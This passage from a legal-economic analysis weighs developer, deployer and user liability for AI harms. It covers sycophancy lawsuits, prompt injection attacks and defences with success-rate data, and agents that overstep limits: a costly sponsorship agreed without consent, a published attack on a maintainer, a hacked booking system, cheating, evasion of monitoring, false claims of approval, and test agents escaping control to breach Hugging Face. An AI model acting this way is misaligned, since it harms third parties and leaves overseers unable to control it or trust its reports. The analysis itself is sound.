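But much of that $100 million is not a cost to society. If the users go to a rival, the rival gains what the first company loses. The least-cost avoider test should therefore count only the enjoyment that users lose, which may be small. The developer will still count its lost market share, however, and may hesitate to act before its competitors do. Liability that applied to every developer would reduce this problem, because a company that gained customers by flattering them would also have to pay for the harm.

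Developers may not have to give up much that users like to reduce sycophancy. In the first Cheng experiment, whether the reply endorsed participants' behaviour affected whether they thought they were in the right, but a warm tone had no significant effect. An assistant could therefore stay friendly while telling people that they owe somebody an apology.

### What the deployer can add

OpenAI's Sunday-night fix shows that a system prompt can reduce sycophancy quickly. A deployer can also write instructions for its own business. The pharmacy chain could tell its assistant never to endorse stopping a prescribed medicine and to offer a call with a pharmacist instead. A pharmacist could write that instruction in a few minutes, and the chain is more likely than the developer to think of it.

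Session limits are less promising for a general assistant. They would interrupt people doing long, ordinary tasks, and users carry their beliefs from one session to the next. In the three-week study, participants felt increasingly understood by the chatbot even though it kept no memory of earlier conversations. A reminder to take a break would disrupt work less than a hard limit, but it would also be easier to ignore.

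Showing a crisis line to someone who mentions suicide costs almost nothing, but having a trained person review the conversation costs much more. If a service flagged one in 1,000 of its 500 million weekly users, and each review took ten minutes at $30 an hour, the reviews would cost $130 million a year. If preventing a death is valued at $10 million, the reviews would justify that cost by preventing 13 deaths a year. Users would also lose some privacy, and a few might stop confiding in anyone.

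Age checks at the $2 assumed earlier would cost $1 billion for the same service, or $50 million if the deployer checked only the 5% of accounts most likely to belong to children. The checks would let the deployer apply stricter rules to children, but they would not help adults in a crisis.

The developer can most cheaply prevent a model's general tendency to flatter, since it controls the training rewards and can test once for everyone. The deployer can more easily notice when a particular customer is in trouble and bring in a person. Users can protect themselves when making ordinary decisions, but they are least able to do so when they are in the most danger.

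### Four lawsuits against OpenAI

Four lawsuits in San Francisco's state court allege that GPT-4o excessively validated users in conversations. OpenAI both developed the model and ran the service, so the plaintiffs don't have to prove whether the developer or the operator was at fault.

The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, sued OpenAI that August. They allege that ChatGPT validated his most harmful thoughts and drew him away from his family. They say OpenAI should have taken precautions such as age verification, parental controls and automatically ending conversations about self-harm. In its answer that November, OpenAI denied causing his death. It said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had broken its terms of use, which required minors to have a parent's consent and barred users from bypassing safeguards.

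Terms of use cost OpenAI very little, but they rely on a teenager in distress to take the precaution. If ChatGPT did refer him to help more than 100 times, the referrals alone were not enough.

In *Carrier v. OpenAI Foundation*, filed in June 2026, Kristie Carrier is suing over the death of her 24-year-old daughter Alice, who died by suicide in July 2025. Carrier alleges that ChatGPT responded appropriately when Alice first mentioned suicide in early 2024, but that later updates made it more agreeable, and that it agreed with Alice when she did not want to call a crisis line. Carrier says that Alice expressed suicidal thoughts about 41 times and that OpenAI's systems never ended a conversation or alerted anyone. She wants the court to order automatic endings to conversations, refusals that users cannot get around, warnings about psychological dependency and quarterly audits by an independent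 monitor.

Ending a conversation automatically could cut off someone who has nobody else to talk to at that moment, a risk the complaint leaves out. Passing the conversation to a trained person would be safer but much more expensive.

Michael Lines, the plaintiff in *Lines v. OpenAI Foundation*, survived a suicide attempt in March 2025. He has bipolar disorder and alleges that, during a manic episode, GPT-4o encouraged his belief that he was Jesus Christ. When he wrote that he feared this was a delusion, the model allegedly replied that "doubt is part of the journey". He argues that the model should have steered him towards a doctor or a crisis line, and he is asking for damages and an order requiring better safeguards. If his account is accurate, he questioned the belief, as a careful user should, and the model talked him out of his doubt. His account, like Carrier's, comes from the initial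 complaint, which does not include OpenAI's side.

Adam Raine's death and Lines's suicide attempt came before the April 2025 update, and Alice Carrier's death came more than two months after OpenAI withdrew it. The plaintiffs are therefore complaining about GPT-4o's ordinary behaviour, and OpenAI can't answer them just by pointing to how quickly it reversed one bad release. Lines and Carrier were adults, so age checks would not have protected them.

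In the fourth case, the victim was not the user. In *Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), filed in April, a woman suing as Jane Doe alleges that GPT-4o reinforced her former boyfriend's delusions and helped him stalk her. The man, a 53-year-old entrepreneur, believed he had discovered a cure for sleep apnea. ChatGPT allegedly rated him a "level 10 in sanity" and wrote clinical-looking reports on the relationship, including one that scored his integrity at 96% and hers at 26%. He sent such reports to her family, friends and colleagues. Doe has not seen his chat logs and bases her account largely on documents and emails he sent her.

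She also alleges that OpenAI had two chances to stop him. In August 2025, its automated system flagged his account for activity related to "Mass Casualty Weapons". The company closed the account and rejected his appeal, then restored the account the next day. In November, Doe reported him by name. OpenAI replied that her report was "extremely serious and troubling", but she says she heard nothing more. Police arrested him in January 2026, and he faced felony charges over bomb threats and assault with a deadly weapon.

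Doe says OpenAI had safer alternatives. It could have kept an earlier rule requiring the model to reject false premises, had the model refuse to write assessments of real, named people, or flagged or ended conversations that showed paranoia and a fixation on somebody. An OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg Government that the company was reviewing the filing, had suspended the relevant accounts, and had continued to improve how ChatGPT recognises and responds to distress (*OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT*, 2026).

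Doe had no control over the conversations, so neither warnings nor a choice of styles could have helped her. Her former boyfriend could have prevented the harm at no cost, but a court found him incompetent to stand trial, so the threat of damages was unlikely to deter him. That leaves OpenAI as the party that could have prevented the harm. Some of Doe's alternatives would affect every user, and a ban on assessing named people would also stop a manager from drafting an honest performance review.

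Reviewing one account after a detailed report is much cheaper. If the review took an employee two hours at $50 an hour, it would cost $100. Some reports will be mistaken or malicious, so OpenAI couldn't ban everyone whom a former partner accuses. But even if only one report in 50 were as serious as Doe's, finding it would cost $5,000, which is very little to spend on stopping months of stalking.

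## Prompt injection through outside content

The users in the sycophancy lawsuits took part in the conversations that went wrong. In a prompt injection, an attacker writes the harmful instructions, and the assistant may encounter them while carrying out an ordinary request.

### Why a model confuses reading matter with orders

When somebody asks an assistant to summarise an email, the model receives one long sequence of tokens, which contains the deployer's system prompt, the user's request and the email itself. The model then estimates, one token at a time,

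p(next token | all the tokens so far).

This calculation does not record who wrote a token or whether that person had the right to give orders. Developers put markers around the different parts of the input and train the model to follow the user rather than the email. The training usually works, but it does not guarantee that the model will ignore instructions in a cleverly written email.

Older software had a similar problem. In an SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a box meant for something like a surname, and the database runs it. Programmers solved this by sending the command and the surname to the database separately, so that it never treats a surname as a command. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warns security staff against expecting a similar cure for language models, which have no separate channel for data. In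 *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which the NCSC published in December 2025, he prefers to think of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a program that someone without authority can trick into using its authority for them.

### One email and four chances to stop it

A bookkeeper asks an email assistant to summarise the morning's messages. One of them, from a stranger, contains an invisible instruction to forward last month's invoices to an outside address. The assistant forwards them, then writes the summary. Four parties besides the attacker could have prevented this. One of them, the host of the outside content, played no part in the failures discussed earlier.

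| Party | What it could have done | What makes this difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Host (the email provider) | Filter out the message before delivery | It doesn't know which assistants will read the message or what they can do |
| Developer | Train the model to disregard such text, and scan incoming content for it | It doesn't know what the invoices are worth |
| Deployer | Stop the assistant from writing to new addresses after it has read a stranger's email | The same rule blocks some legitimate work |
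| User | Leave the mailbox unconnected | The assistant is then useless for email |

The attacker could have avoided the harm at no cost, but is usually as hard to find and deter as a determined jailbreaker.

Such emails exist outside the laboratory. In October 2026, *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the security company Barracuda had found phishing emails designed to manipulate both the reader and the reader's AI assistant. Anthropic points out that an attacker doesn't have to choose a victim, because the same email can go to a thousand inboxes. Any agent that can both read private data and act for the user is exposed.

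The damage can go well beyond leaked files. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an attack found by an automated attacker that the company built to test the agent in its Atlas browser. The user asked for an out-of-office reply, but the agent came across a planted email, followed its instructions and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive.

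The host's filter looks like the cheapest precaution, since email providers already scan for spam, but it can only catch what it recognises. David C warns against relying on lists of known bad phrases, since an attacker can reword a message in endless ways. OpenAI has found that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, the tricks that fraudsters use on people (*Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection*, 2026). A message that looks like a supplier's polite request for last month's invoices may contain nothing for a filter to catch. Host filtering also offers no protection when the attacker runs the website, as can happen on the open web.

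### Neither OpenAI nor the NCSC expects a complete cure

David C thinks there is "a good chance" that nobody will ever properly mitigate prompt injection the way programmers mitigated SQL injection. He advises buyers to beware of any product that claims to stop it, and writes that a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for a language model. OpenAI reached much the same view two weeks later, calling the problem "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and comparing it to online scams, though it expects to keep reducing the risk.

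A successful attack doesn't show that anybody was careless, because some attacks will succeed whatever precautions are taken. But a developer or deployer that has read these statements can't call an attack unforeseeable. A court applying Hand's formula would have to ask how far each party had reduced the risk and what a further reduction would have cost.

### How often attacks succeed

The best public comparison comes from a benchmark by Gray Swan, the company whose automated attacker also tested Fable 5.1 for jailbreaks. The benchmark grew out of a public competition, described by Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in which contestants tried to make agents leak data, destroy files, compromise systems or spend money. The research team includes staff from Gray Swan, from three AI developers and from the British and American government testing institutes. For the benchmark, Gray Swan kept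 about 1,800 attacks that worked well across several models. The table uses results that Anthropic and OpenAI published in September 2026 to show the chance that an attacker gets through within a given number of attempts.

| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |
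| GPT-6 Astra | – | – | 8.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | – | – | 9.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | – | 27.0% |

Gray Swan tested the Claude models without their specific protections against prompt injection, while the figure for Astra in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes safeguards. Despite this difference, the table shows that the choice of model can change the risk many times over. In OpenAI's own tests, the attack success rate fell from 3.77% for Sol to 0.21% for Astra, a larger improvement than Gray Swan found. But OpenAI trains its models against the same kind of automated attacker it uses in those tests, so Gray Swan's threefold improvement is probably the safer estimate.

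Testing a model against a fixed list of attacks overstates its resistance, because real attackers can adapt. Anthropic therefore also used a Gray Swan attacker that had trained on the test scenarios and had 200 attempts at each. In coding tasks, 57% of its attempts succeeded against Fable 5.1. After Anthropic added probes, which inspect incoming content before the model acts on it, the rate fell to 13%. However, at least one attempt still succeeded in 36 of the 40 scenarios, compared with 38 before.

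The reason is simple arithmetic. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of n independent attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each attempt has a 57% chance of success, an attacker needs three attempts for a 90% chance that at least one succeeds. At 13%, the attacker needs about 17. The probes are therefore much more useful if somebody notices the first few failures. David C recommends logging failed actions for this reason, and the deployer usually has the logs. Anthropic regards the test as much harsher than real life, where attackers don't know the exact set-up and risk detection each time they try.

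In the same test, a safeguard against jailbreaks made honest users easier to attack. When Fable 5.1's cybersecurity classifier blocks a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. This happened to about 64% of the requests in the coding test. Every successful attack came through the older model, with none among the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. On the fixed list of attacks, the switch to the older model made no difference. Only the developer can fix the problem, and a deployer might not know that the switch happens.

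Good results also do not last long. In February 2026, according to the technology news site VentureBeat, Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. But when it operated a computer through the screen, the attacker got through by the 200th attempt in 78.6% of cases, or 57.1% with safeguards. By September the pattern had reversed. Attackers got through to Fable 5.1 in only 2 of 14 screen-based scenarios, but in nearly all the coding ones. A deployer that chose coding tools in February because they looked safe would have been relying on the weakness of the attackers at the time.

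Anthropic's strongest set of safeguards, called auto mode, adds a second classifier that checks the agent's actions before they happen. In 110 browser scenarios with ten attempts each, no attack succeeded against Fable 5.1 with auto mode on, compared with 2.6% of attempts without safeguards. That is encouraging, but Anthropic developed the attacks against an older model, and zero failures in 110 scenarios is consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 2.7%.

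Deployers can compare models only if developers publish their prompt injection results. In the spring, VentureBeat found that Anthropic published results for four kinds of task and OpenAI for one, without showing how the success rate rose with repeated attempts. Google published none for its Gemini 3 models. OpenAI's September results supply some of the missing information.

### Limiting what an agent can do

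A deployer can also assume that some attacks will get through and limit the damage they can do. David C recommends safeguards that don't depend on a language model's judgment. He calls a 2025 paper by Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich one of the first major publications on this approach.

CaMeL splits the assistant into two models. Suppose the bookkeeper asks it to send a contract to the address in a client's latest email. The first model receives only this request and writes a short program to find the email, extract the address and send the contract. The second model reads the email and extracts the address, but it can't send anything. Ordinary software then runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from, and blocks any step that breaks the deployer's rules, such as sending a confidential file to an address that a stranger supplied. A hostile email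 can still supply a false address, but it can't add a step to the program.

Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a set of 97 tasks involving email, banking, travel and workplace messages. CaMeL completed 77% of them with provable security, while the same kind of agent without the protection completed 84%, so the deployer loses about one in twelve of the tasks the agent could otherwise do. CaMeL also processes nearly three times as much text on a typical task, so it costs more to run.

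With CaMeL, the agent can no longer do some tasks that people want. If the bookkeeper says "do what my boss asks in her email", the first model can't write a program, because it isn't allowed to read the email. CaMeL also doesn't stop an email from making the second model write a false summary. And the deployer or its customer has to write the rules about who may receive what.

A simpler rule is to reduce the model's privileges to those of whoever wrote the text it is reading. David C takes this rule from a discussion between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. An assistant that opens a stranger's email could then do only what the firm would let that stranger do. The rule would have protected the invoices, but it would also stop the assistant from looking up an order to answer a new customer's question. Its author acknowledged that it would "massively limit the capabilities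 of AI agents", according to The Record, a cybersecurity news site.

### Three numbers multiplied together

The expected loss from prompt injection is roughly

hostile encounters × success rate × loss within reach.

A hostile encounter occurs when an agent reads an attacker's text. The loss within reach is the damage that a successful attack can do with the agent's accounts and powers. Hosts mainly influence the number of hostile encounters, developers the share in which the attack succeeds, and deployers the loss within reach. Users affect the number of encounters and the loss within reach when they decide what to connect.

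If an email assistant receives 10,000 hostile messages a year, 1% of them succeed, and each success costs $500, the expected annual loss is $50,000. The developer could cut the success rate by 90%, or the deployer could cut the loss a successful message can cause by the same proportion.

| | 1% succeed | 0.1% succeed |
|---|---|---|
| $500 within reach | $50,000 | $5,000 |
| $50 within reach | $5,000 | $500 |

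Whichever party acts first saves $45,000, and the other then saves only $4,500. The second cut is worth making only if it costs less than $4,500.

Suppose the deployer makes its cut with a design that loses as many tasks as CaMeL does, and the assistant handles 500,000 tasks a year. Users would have to do an extra 35,000 tasks themselves. At one minute each and $30 an hour, that costs $17,500. If computing normally costs 1 cent per task, the extra processing adds about $9,000, for a total of $26,500. The design is worth having if the developer has done nothing, but it costs almost six times what it saves if the developer has already made its cut.

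This calculation assumes that the success rate will stay at 0.1%, which the coding results make hard to believe. Suppose there is a 5% chance each year that attackers find a method that works 20% of the time. The average success rate is then about 1.1%, although in most years it will be 0.1%. The expected loss rises from $5,000 to nearly $55,000, and the deployer's restrictions save about $49,000, almost twice what they cost. A limit on what an agent can reach is valuable mainly because it still holds when the model's defences fail.

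Losses also vary widely around the average from one customer to another. If the assistant works for law firms that handle clients' money, a successful attack might cost $50,000. Even at a success rate of 0.1%, 10,000 hostile messages would cost $500,000 a year, and a tenfold cut in what the agent can reach would save $450,000. Attackers would probably also send more messages to such firms. The developer can't easily tell a law firm's assistant from a builder's, and restricting every agent to protect the law firms would leave builders with assistants that can do fewer tasks, for very little benefit to them.

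The natural first step is still for the developer to train the model to resist these attacks. If that training costs $5 million and protects 1,000 deployers like the first one, it saves $45 million, and deployers lose no tasks unless it makes the model too suspicious of ordinary emails. But the developer can't reduce the attacks' success rate to zero, and a deployer can't eliminate the loss without making the agent useless. Sharing the loss is easiest to defend when, as here, each party controls part of the solution. If a court held only the developer liable, deployers could connect a payments account to an assistant that reads strangers' emails without being liable for the resulting losses.

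### Can users tell which accounts are safe to connect?

OpenAI sensibly advises users of its browser agent to let it work without being logged in where possible, or to log in only to the sites a task requires. It also recommends giving the agent specific tasks, because a broad instruction such as dealing with all their emails leaves more room for hidden text to influence it. Users are also told to read the agent's requests for confirmation, though people don't always do this carefully.

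Users do know some things that nobody else does. The bookkeeper knows that one mailbox contains invoices and another only newsletters. But the risk also depends on how often attacks succeed against a particular model on a particular kind of task, and even specialists measuring that rate saw it change within months.

The danger also depends on which tools and accounts an agent combines. An agent that only reads public web pages has nothing to steal, and one that can make payments but never reads outside text is hard for an outsider to manipulate. An agent that does both creates a route from the web page to the bank account. Connecting four sources of outside text and five accounts that hold something valuable creates 20 such routes. Few people will think about all 20 when an app asks permission to read their calendar. Software could list them instantly, so the deployer can check them with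 far less effort than users can.

OpenAI's first piece of advice, to work while logged out, also conflicts with the product's purpose. A logged-out assistant can compare prices, but it can't summarise a user's mailbox. If users can stay safe only by avoiding the main feature, they lose all of its value by taking the precaution.

A large company is in a better position because its IT department can decide which accounts any assistant may reach, test the result and watch the logs. It is reasonable to expect the company to prevent some of the loss, but there is very little reason to expect that of a retired person who has connected an assistant to their accounts.

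### What the cloud industry's model can offer

Cloud providers have long divided responsibility for security with their customers under the shared-responsibility model. Amazon Web Services, for example, calls its own part security "of" the cloud and the customer's part security "in" the cloud. The provider protects the buildings, the machines and the software that keeps customers' systems separate, while the customer decides who can open its files and keeps its own programs up to date.

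The customer's half applies well to AI agents. Just as a cloud customer decides who has access to its data, a deployer decides which accounts, files and payment powers an agent has. The deployer also knows better than the developer which of these the agent needs.

The provider's half of the cloud industry's division of responsibility transfers badly to AI models. A cloud customer can normally assume that a stranger's program on the same machine won't read its memory, but a deployer can't assume that a model won't follow instructions in a stranger's email, because models lack a barrier between instructions and data. The deployer has to plan for regular failures in a model it doesn't control, and it needs to know how often they happen. *Regulating AI Agents* argues that agents widen existing knowledge gaps between the companies that supply models, those that build systems and those that use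 them. For a similar division to work, developers would have to publish attack success rates for each kind of task, update them when better attacks appear, and tell deployers when a weaker model is answering.

The cloud model also covers only two parties, leaving out the host of a hostile page and the builder's client whose bank details were on the stolen invoices.

Even in the cloud, the customer responsible for a task wasn't always the one who could do it most cheaply. In 2019, a hacker exploited a firewall that the bank Capital One had misconfigured on Amazon's cloud. The firewall passed on a request that the hacker had no right to make, and Amazon's system returned credentials that gave access to data on about 100 million Americans. This was an ordinary confused deputy problem, of the kind that can be fixed. A US regulator fined the bank $80 million in 2020, but by then Amazon had released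 a version of the system that made such attacks harder for every customer that switched to it.

David C similarly credits better defaults with much of the decline in SQL injection, which came only after a decade of breaches. Companies that supply software for building agents could, by default, stop an assistant from sending files to new addresses once it has read a stranger's email. They would design this restriction once, and a deployer that needed to send such files could turn it off. That deployer would be deliberately putting more within an attacker's reach, which is a good reason for it to bear the extra loss.

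## Agents that exceed their instructions

An agent can also misuse its accounts and powers without any prompt injection, because an unauthorised step helps to achieve its user's goal.

### Three small cases

*Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) describes two cases from early 2026. In one, reported by the *New York Times*, Sebastian Heyneman asked an AI agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent negotiated with a Swiss businessman and agreed to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, or about $31,000. Heyneman said he couldn't pay, the organisers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly €4,000 to attend.

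In the other case, an operator set up a coding agent to find bugs in software projects, propose fixes and write a blog. After a software maintainer rejected one of its proposals, the agent published a personal attack on the maintainer. The operator had reportedly given it minimal instructions and did not read the post before it appeared.

The third case comes from Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*. A user in Australia asked an agent to get him into a sold-out fitness class, and it allegedly hacked the booking system and bumped somebody else.

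The table shows what four precautions would probably have done in each case.

| Precaution | Davos sponsorship | Attack on the maintainer | Fitness class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending limit | Stops a payment, but not a promise to pay | No effect | No effect |
| Narrower permissions | The agent can discuss terms but not accept them | The agent can propose fixes but not publish posts | The agent can use only the normal booking functions |
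| Confirmation step | The user sees the price before agreeing to it | The operator reads the post first | The user learns of the hack, but might approve it |
| Better-trained model | The agent reports the offer and waits | The agent accepts the rejection | The agent joins the waiting list |

The spending limit is the simplest of these to build, but it would have done little even in Davos. Software can easily block a card payment over $500, but to block an emailed promise of $31,000 it has to detect the promise, and it will sometimes get that wrong.

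A confirmation step would have worked better. If Heyneman had needed a minute to read the offer, his time would have cost 50 cents at the $30 an hour assumed earlier, and the decision would have waited until morning. If his loss was roughly $4,000, asking for confirmation is worthwhile when more than one such commitment in 8,000 would otherwise go this badly.

The coding agent's operator could have read the post in five minutes, at a cost of $2.50. Switching off the blog would have cost even less and still let the agent fix bugs. But the harm fell on the maintainer, so an operator who expected no liability had little reason to do either. In the fitness case, the user even stood to gain. Confirmation steps therefore protect users from their own agents better than they protect anyone else.

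Permissions don't depend on the user's goodwill, but they would have been hard to set for the fitness class. An agent that can send a booking request to a website can usually send it other requests too, so the deployer would have had to know which ones were improper. The booking company could have made its system more secure, but every other small company with a booking page would have to do the same.

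That leaves the developer, which can train the model once for all users. If the training cost $5 million and the model had 10 million users, that would be 50 cents per user, the same as the cost of one confirmation in Davos.

### How much the choice of model matters

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, includes a test of how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. In *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, Faisal (2026) gives the example of an agent that was asked to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

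| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The differences within a single company are good evidence of the developer's influence. Anthropic's rate fell from 14.1% to 4.1% between Opus 5 and Opus 5.5. In these tests, a deployer that switched from Gemini 3.8 Flash to Gemini 4 Neon would avoid about seven out of eight cheats without changing anything else. (Some of that gap may reflect the size of the two models, since Google's Flash models are its smaller, cheaper ones.)

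The table is less useful for choosing between the best models, because the true rate for Opus 5.5 could plausibly be anywhere from 1.2% to 7.8%. A low score here also doesn't imply a low score on tests of other dangers, since Google's newest models were among the strongest against prompt injection. Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself, but it also sells private evaluations to developers.

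The rates also don't measure how often agents overreach in everyday use, because Gray Swan wrote its 25 scenarios to look for cheating. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 real coding sessions for the research organisation Transluce. Around 2% of sessions included severe cases of evading monitoring, and around 2% included severe cases of misrepresenting success. Some agents added code to the main version of a program without authorisation, and some falsely claimed that a reviewing agent had approved their work.

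Most overreach seems to do little damage. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad* is a public collection of 3,607 incidents that users reported online. An AI classifier labelled 43.4% of them as overeagerness. Across all the incidents, it rated the harm as negligible or minor in 79% and as severe, meaning irreversible or critical, in 3.4%. Nobody has verified the reports, and people are more likely to post about a deleted database than about an unwanted code comment, so the true share of severe cases may be lower. If the pattern is roughly right, it makes sense to concentrate precautions on the few irreversible actions.

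### What deployers can change

The same model can behave differently depending on how a deployer uses it. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, using six leading models. The agents could see a shared record of their teammates' work. Agents that rarely cheated when working alone cheated 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. When they later moved to a new problem with an empty record, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of agents that had seen no earlier work.

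Most agents copied a cheat even when it was marked as rejected. A deployer that runs agents in teams would probably do better to remove the cheat from the shared record before other agents read it. This takes little effort if the deployer catches the cheat in time. The developer can't do this because it doesn't control the record.

Deployers and users can also tell an agent not to cheat. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, tested this on 22 models with 23 hacking exercises. Cheating included searching the internet for a published solution. The strictest instructions, which listed the forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%.

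That is a large improvement for a few sentences, but four of the models cheated more when told not to, so a deployer has to test the instructions on the model it uses. At an assumed $1 a run, testing 23 tasks once with the instructions and once without would cost $46, plus someone's time to check the results.

### Permission prompts that people will read

Yao notes that two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, can already require approval for actions such as running commands or using the network. These prompts follow technical boundaries, which don't always match the legal and financial ones. Once a user has allowed an agent to send email, a message promising $31,000 is technically no different from one asking about the weather. Yao would require confirmation before any action that is irreversible, affects a third party, commits significant money or has legal consequences.

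Asking users to confirm an agent's actions prevents harm only if they read what they are approving. Most requests deserve approval, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that users aren't reading. A deployer could measure this better by occasionally planting a harmful request, with the action disabled, and counting how many users approve it.

Suppose an agent takes 100 actions a day that might need approval, and one in 1,000 would do $500 of harm. The expected harm is then $50 a day. Suppose also that a user who reads a request carefully catches a harmful one 80% of the time.

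| Approach | Cost of the user's time per day | Harm prevented per day |
|---|---|---|
| Ask about all 100, and the user reads each for 10 seconds | $8.33 | $40 |
| Ask about all 100, but the user reads only 10 and clicks through the rest in a second each | $1.58 | $4 |
| Ask only about the 5 riskiest, which carry 90% of the harm, and the user reads each for a minute | $2.50 | $36 |

If the user stays attentive, asking about all 100 actions prevents slightly more harm than asking about only the five risky ones, but it takes more than three times as long. Few people would read 100 requests a day for long. The deployer has to identify the risky actions, which is easier for bank transfers than for blog posts. Ordinary software or a second classifier, like the one in Anthropic's auto mode, could check the other 95.

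The wrong liability rule could lead deployers to ask users for approval too often. If a deployer escapes liability whenever the user has clicked "approve", each extra prompt protects the deployer and takes up the user's time. This resembles the earlier problem of professionals who tick a box to show that they reviewed an AI system's recommendation.

Yao proposes counting a user's consent only to the extent that it was informed, specific and proportionate to the risk. Under this view, someone who knowingly switches an agent to an autonomous mode may share the blame for what follows. But permission to send replies automatically would not cover false accusations against a stranger.

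Limiting an agent's permissions relies less on the user's attention, but the agent then finishes less work. With CaMeL, the loss was about one task in twelve. Simpler limits can prevent much less work. If only 2% of an assistant's tasks involve a payment, the deployer can switch payments off by default without affecting the other 98%, and let users switch them on for a particular task.

### Reconstructing who departed from the plan

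After an accident, a court needs to know what the user asked for and where the agent went beyond it. Yao distinguishes three types of interaction between a person and an AI system:

- In pure tool use, the person controls each step, as with a search engine. Ordinary law on defective products and missing warnings applies.
- In collaborative planning, one side sets the direction and the other carries it out. The user may set a goal and leave the agent to choose the means, as in Davos. Or the system may advise and the person act, as when lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented.
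- In autonomous drift, the agent replaces the user's goal with another one or pursues something that the user never endorsed.

One incident can involve more than one type. The coding agent was pursuing its operator's goal when it proposed a fix, but Yao thinks it was moving towards drift when it wrote the attack. A court should therefore classify the harmful step rather than the whole episode.

The evidence for this is the interaction log, a timestamped record of the user's instructions, the agent's actions, its permissions and any approvals. Yao wants courts to use the log to determine whether the user set an overall goal, whether a chain of stated subgoals or actions connects that goal to the harmful step, whether the step was within the agent's permissions, and whether it crossed a high-risk boundary without confirmation.

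When an agent pursues an authorised goal by unauthorised means, Yao compares the user to someone who hires an independent contractor. The client decides what to build but not how, and is generally not liable for the contractor's methods. Responsibility would then tend to fall on the developer or deployer that left the agent unconstrained, unless the user knowingly approved the means. The fitness class case seems to fit this description, since the agent hacked the booking system to get the place the user wanted.

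Yao applies the legal idea of a "frolic" to drift. In a frolic, an employee abandons the job to do something personal, and the employer stops being liable. The user would likewise owe nothing, and the developer would be strictly liable for a design that let the agent leave its task without checking back.

The comparison with contractors is weak because a human contractor outside the client's control can still be sued, and so has a reason to be careful, while an AI agent has no money to lose. Moving liability away from the user helps only if it falls on someone who could have prevented the harm, and Yao often leaves open whether that should be the developer or the deployer.

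The log can also help answer that question. If the coding agent could publish posts because the deployer had switched publishing on for everyone, the deployer could have prevented the attack with a different default. If the operator had switched it on after a clear warning, the operator was probably the least-cost avoider. And if the agent behaved badly across many products with different settings, changing the model is probably the cheapest fix.

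Keeping logs is cheap. If a session takes up a megabyte and storage costs 2 cents per gigabyte per month, storing a million sessions for a year costs about $240. Privacy is a larger concern, since the logs may contain users' emails and bank details. Yao would allow courts to draw conclusions against a party that controlled the logging and failed to keep proper records, which would give that party a reason to keep them.

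Software outside the agent's control should write the log. Some agents in Zhang's study claimed approvals they had never received, so an agent's own account of what it did is poor evidence.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The least-cost avoider test should be easier to apply when one company is the developer, the deployer and the user. OpenAI was all three in July 2026, when agents it was testing attacked Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), about 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days. Hugging Face concluded that the agents were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test. It found that they had accessed five customer datasets but had not affected any other models, datasets or applications that its customers use.

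California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco on November 16. In the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, he alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable". He says OpenAI knew that its models could behave destructively, yet removed safeguards during testing and used a flawed test environment without proper oversight. In the weeks before the attack, OpenAI allegedly ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped and were misusing other organisations' resources. By its own account, OpenAI learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told the company days later.

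Bonta also accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about how closely it supervised its tests. The company allegedly admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but disclosed 27 of those publicly. He says OpenAI gave his office little more than blog posts, other public information and redacted messages.

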